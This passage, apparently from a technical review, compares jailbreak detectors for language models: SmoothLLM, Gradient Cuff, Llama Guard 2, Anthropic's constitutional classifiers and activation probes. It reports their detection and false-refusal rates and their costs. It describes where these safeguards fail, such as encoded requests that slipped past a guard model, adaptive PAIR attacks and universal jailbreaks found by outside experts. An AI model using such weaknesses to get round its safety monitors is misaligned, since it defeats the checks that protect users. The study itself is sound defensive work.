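| SmoothLLM | 55.6% | 0% | 24.8% | 90.8% | 41.3% | 0% | 4.24 s |
| Gradient Cuff | 89.2% | 49.2% | 69.4% | 100% | 74.3% | 3.4% | 4.59 s |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73.0% | 83.0% | 73.0% | 49.0% | 77.3% | 4.0% | Not given |

These figures include Vicuna's own refusals, which averaged 23.3% without a defence. They also understate SmoothLLM's protection, because its changes often produce harmless replies that aren't refusals. When other language models judged the replies, about 24% of attacks succeeded against SmoothLLM and 12–13% against Gradient Cuff, compared with 43–46% without a defence.

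With Llama 2 as the protected model, Gradient Cuff refused 88.3% of attacks on average and Llama Guard 2 refused 76.0%. Encoded requests account for the whole difference. Llama 2 and the guard together refused only 4% of them, so the guard must have missed nearly all of them. On the other five attacks, Llama Guard 2 averaged 90.4% and Gradient Cuff 89.9%. A trained guard can therefore match a detector that needs 110 replies, but it may fail when a request takes an unfamiliar form.

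Gradient Cuff is weaker against attackers who know about it. When PAIR also had to get past the detector, the share of its prompts refused on Vicuna fell from 69.4% to 35.6%.

Vicuna and Llama 2 are old models, so these detection rates are weak evidence of how well the detectors would work with current ones. The number of replies required is more lasting, since a detector that needs 110 replies needs them from any model. A larger model uses more compute for each reply.

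### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has addressed the shortage of labelled data by generating its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. A language model not trained to refuse harmful requests wrote examples of each kind, and the researchers used translation, paraphrasing and known jailbreak techniques to add variety. They trained one classifier on this data to check prompts and another to score each reply as the model writes it, so that the system can stop a harmful reply partway through.

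In more than 3,000 hours of testing the first version, no tester found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical.

An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, blocked more than 95% of attacks that used techniques left out of its training data, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. It added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and 0.38 percentage points to the share of conversations refused. The increase in refusals is uncertain because it amounts to only about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled.

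Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, redesigned the system after finding that some harmful replies looked innocent without the prompt. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the prompt and reply together. Next they put a smaller classifier in front of it, so that the larger one checked only about 10% of traffic. In the final version, a linear probe replaced the smaller classifier. The probe reads the protected model's activations, another name for its hidden features, and computes the probability of harm at each token t:

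p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t contains the activations from all layers, σ converts a logit into a probability, and W and b are learned in training. The probe needs very little computation because the model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

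Each training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may start harmlessly. To avoid teaching the probe to flag harmless openings, training gives most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. Averaging the logits over 16 tokens also keeps a single odd token from raising an alarm.

The table compares the four designs. A serious failure is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

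| Design | Computation relative to the first design | Serious failures per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the older safeguards' cost, not of the cost of running the model. If those safeguards added 23.7% to that running cost, as in the 2025 tests, the new ones would add about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the models have changed since then.

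Cunningham and colleagues' final refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% rate of their own version of the older design. This comparison is fairer than the one they make with the earlier rate of 0.38%, which suggests a nearly eightfold improvement. A rate of 0.05% is far below the false alarm rates of most detectors of altered text and amounts to 500 refusals per million exchanges, some of which may be correct.

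The results don't show that adding the probe made the system safer. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, compared with the 1.7 expected at the previous design's failure rate. There is stronger evidence that the newer designs are safer than the first. Together, the three newer designs had eight serious failures in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the first design's rate. But experts outside the main testing programme found universal jailbreaks against the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

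### Whether inside access makes detection cheaper

Access to the model's internals greatly reduced Anthropic's cost of detection. In the version with two classifiers, the small one accounted for about 77% of the cost, so replacing it with a nearly free probe would lower the relative cost from 27.8% to about 6.4%. The probe also sent only 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier instead of 10%, which further lowers the cost to about 3.5%, the figure Cunningham and colleagues report.

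But much of the earlier saving didn't require inside access. Newer models, more efficient software and the two-stage arrangement had already cut the cost to less than a fifth of the single classifier's. A customer or security firm could therefore save money in the same way by using two guard models of different sizes. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for biology, in which a fast topic classifier selects the exchanges that need a closer check.

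Access to a model's internals saves little if the detector needs extra computation to use it. GradSafe needs a backward pass for every prompt, and Gradient Cuff needs up to 110 replies. A probe is closer to RDE, which reads features that a text classifier has already computed. Unlike RDE, the probe needs labelled examples, but about a quarter of the data that Anthropic had already generated for its classifiers was enough. A provider would probably have to train a new probe for each model, because activations differ between models.

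The probe was also useful alongside a separate classifier. In tests on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the scores of the probe and the classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers. Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores stopped more attacks than using either alone. But the probe was more likely to flag harmless scientific questions, so a provider with many scientists among its customers would still need the second check.
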